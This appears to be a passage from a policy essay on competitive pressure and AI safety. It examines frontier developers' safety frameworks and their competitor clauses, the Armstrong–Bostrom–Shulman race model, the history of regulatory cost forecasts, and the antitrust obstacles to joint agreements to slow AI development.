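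Anthropic has since accepted delays as well. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next training run from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" but called the later start a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

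Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, and that the company's profitable products arrived on schedule. The post also quotes the company's share prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The shares rose by about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement, as Nolan (2026) also reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcome caution, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

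### Competitor clauses and the fall in industry custom

A court can consider industry custom under *The T.J. Hooper*, and that custom includes developers' frameworks. In the leading frameworks, some safeguards now depend on what other companies do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The company reasoned that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective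 than the rival. In a May 2026 announcement about legal compliance, the company called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), and in August it began rewriting the framework.

Google DeepMind added a broader condition in February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The clause has none of OpenAI's conditions. The company reasoned that some measures do little good unless everyone takes them. Securing one model's weights, for instance, doesn't protect the public if thieves can steal an equally capable model from another developer. In September 2025 Google DeepMind strengthened other parts of the framework, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to some large-scale internal use.

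Versions of Anthropic's safety policy from October 2024 onward already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, provided that it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The February 2026 rewrite went much further. The company separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer promised to follow those recommendations on its own. It justified the change by saying that tests had not clearly shown whether its models had crossed its thresholds, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the later safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

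The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out commitments for three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
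|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

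These promises do not cover the situation that matters most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Since April, Anthropic has said that it may still pause in that case and would strongly consider it, but it has not promised to.

The clauses can also interact. If a fourth company released a very capable model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, provided its conditions were met, but would have to keep them above that company's level. Google DeepMind might cite the same release, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would no longer apply because one competitor wasn't careful. All three would have followed their frameworks, but the standard set by industry custom would have fallen.

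Opinion on Anthropic's change is divided. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow, but warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Honesty is a fair defence of the change, but the change still affects custom, because the first framework of this kind no longer contains the promise that made it notable.

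Competition has also raised the standard of customary practice in the industry. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. Firms seem much more willing to copy one another's documents and filters, which cost relatively little, than to copy a commitment to stop.

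### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models mathematically how competition reduces safety. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, and if the AI does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

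A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d* to the rival and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the rival prefers to stay behind as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

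| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A team with a comfortable lead can be more cautious without losing the race, and a team that is less hostile to its rivals finds losing more tolerable. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In a model where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster when teams are fully hostile to each other is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

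More surprisingly, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the same two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result isn't an argument against publishing risk assessments in general, because the information in the model concerns capability. Publishing an AI system's score on a coding test might intensify a race, but evidence that a rival has strong safeguards might ease it.

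The percentages describe a hypothetical race and aren't estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real companies release many AI systems and learn from accidents. It leaves out courts, regulators and customers who value reliability. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though some also improve the product, as when a bank prefers an AI system that stays within access controls. The model fits best when a safeguard slows development, customers don't notice it, and the company expects whoever finishes first to take most of the gains.

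The model also shows why a rule that binds both teams differs from a promise by one team. If the law required both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20%, and the more capable team would still win.

### Predictions of ruin in older industries

Companies often say that a new safety rule would be impossible to meet or would ruin them, and researchers have compared some of these forecasts with what happened. The best-known case is vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich disclosed that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a rare liver cancer. That year, OSHA cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to one.

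The plastics industry argued that nobody could meet OSHA's new limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, and one study for manufacturers predicted that up to 2.2 million jobs would be lost if plants closed. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1975, holding that OSHA could require companies to improve on existing technology. Producers soon found ways to contain the gas and remove it from the plastic, and most met the limit within about two years. They spent roughly a quarter of the approximately $1 billion that a government consultant had forecast, and the industry kept growing.

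In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, reviewed eight OSHA rules, including those on vinyl chloride and cotton dust. Where comparable figures existed, industries had generally spent less than forecast, often because they had found methods that OSHA had not considered. Eight cases are too few for a reliable average, and the office could study only rules with enough records.

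Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later results for 28 rules, most of them environmental or workplace rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For the other 11, they were roughly accurate or the evidence was unclear. Most of the forecasts came from regulators, who have less reason than companies to exaggerate.

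For rules by OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and the errors were about equally split between too high and too low. But total costs were lower than estimated, partly because the rules had less effect than expected, sometimes because companies didn't fully comply. A total below the estimate may therefore reflect invention or a rule that achieved less than intended. Invention mattered most where a rule gave companies a financial incentive and let them choose how to comply.

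These studies justify some scepticism when a developer says that a test is impossible, but not the assumption that every safety measure will turn out cheap. They measured mostly equipment and operating costs, while a frontier developer's main fear is reaching the market late. A PVC manufacturer did not expect to lose the market because of a month's delay.

### The case for releasing sooner

Delaying a release has drawbacks for the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix security flaws before criminals have equally good tools. Delay also postpones medical research and the models' other benefits.

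This argument supports early access for defenders more than early release to everyone. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, in which consortium members used a restricted model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The developer still needs to assess the model first, but it can give a small group of known users access under conditions that would be inadequate for the public.

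A second argument is that cautious developers lose the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic warns in its current policy that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, considers the slowdown Amodei calls for insufficient.

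The worry about rivals is strongest when one company pauses for a long time. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back from February to June had probably erased "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A month of testing erases less of a lead, and part of it can overlap with training. The argument about rivals is also awkward because every developer can make it. If each believes it is the responsible one, each has a reason to hurry, and all of them test less.

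### Which remedies address which pressure

The simplest remedy for biased estimates is to exclude competitive loss from the calculation. In the worked example of a $40 million test, this removes the item that made the test look far too expensive. But a company that can't cite lost sales may present the same objection as a technical difficulty, so the exclusion works only if someone else can check that claim. It also doesn't give testers more time.

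Independent assessors can examine a developer's claim that a safeguard is not feasible. Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators such as METR work inside frontier companies with access like that of employees, much as American bank supervisors work inside large banks. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for others. An evaluator who can see the release calendar, the staffing and the rejected safeguards can tell whether an obstacle is technical or commercial.

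Anthropic's policy has sensible rules for choosing reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with companies like it. The timing is less satisfactory because reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so the board could act before they finish. The company says it will try to move the review earlier. Illinois's audits under SB 315 check compliance once a year and would rarely affect a particular launch.

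Legislators also need to make sure enough assessors exist. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use a sensor that starts a mechanical press once the operator's hands are clear, but only if an approved independent organisation validated the installation. No organisation applied for approval, so factories could not use the device. A rule that makes every release depend on an outside evaluator could similarly block releases, or push developers towards whichever evaluator is available soonest.

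A fixed testing period, which the federal early-access scheme lacks, would most directly protect testers' time. The period should start when the developer hands over a nearly final model, and restart if the developer changes the model materially. Otherwise the company could submit an early version for testing and release something else. The law should also set a minimum amount of testing for each model, not just how often testing must happen. Anthropic found that its three-month cycle led teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

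Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, and Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Tech Trenches points out that the voluntary version exempts safety work and lets the company decide what qualifies. A waiting period must also come with a duty to act, because it achieves nothing if the company leaves the model idle or ignores the results.

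Giving all developers the same duties addresses competitive pressure directly, and a legal minimum stops industry practice from slipping further. Anthropic's policy supports this approach in principle and calls for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and for countries to harmonise their rules. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which is a reason to limit the duty to frontier models. A national law can't slow a foreign developer that stays out of the country's market, but it can deny that developer customers there, which reduces the reward for skipping the tests.

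### Joint commitments and antitrust law

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and called for slower improvement in model capabilities (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development, CBS News reports.

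The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a promise to slow development together could look like a limit on output. A joint investment in safety research, after which each company sets its own timetable, would carry much less antitrust risk.

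Wanting to improve safety is a poor defence under antitrust law for an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed on a safety test could distinguish their case by arguing that the test helps customers trust the product. If they argued instead that competition makes them careless, they would be close to the argument the Court rejected.

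Informal approval from officials doesn't remove the antitrust risk either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the knowledge or tacit approval of government employees gave oil companies no immunity. Developers who signed the White House accord in September therefore can't assume that it protects any agreement they make about release dates.

Developers already face antitrust risk. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The allegations are unproven, and publicly endorsing an idea does not necessarily amount to an agreement. But private claimants can recover three times their losses, enough to make company lawyers cautious about even harmless meetings.

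AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading firms from new rivals. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, sees no need for an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

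Antitrust law allows most technical cooperation between developers. In 2014 the two US federal antitrust agencies stated that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and developers could share test methods and reports of dangerous behaviour on similar terms. Mondaq notes that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies also lack general guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published by aicentral, adds that a company that helps set a common safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models.

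A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop private claimants from suing. Congress could create a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on minimum testing periods, provided that a public official attends the discussions and the companies don't discuss prices or customers. A statute that imposed the testing period would be simpler, because developers would need no agreement with their rivals. Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together for such a statute.
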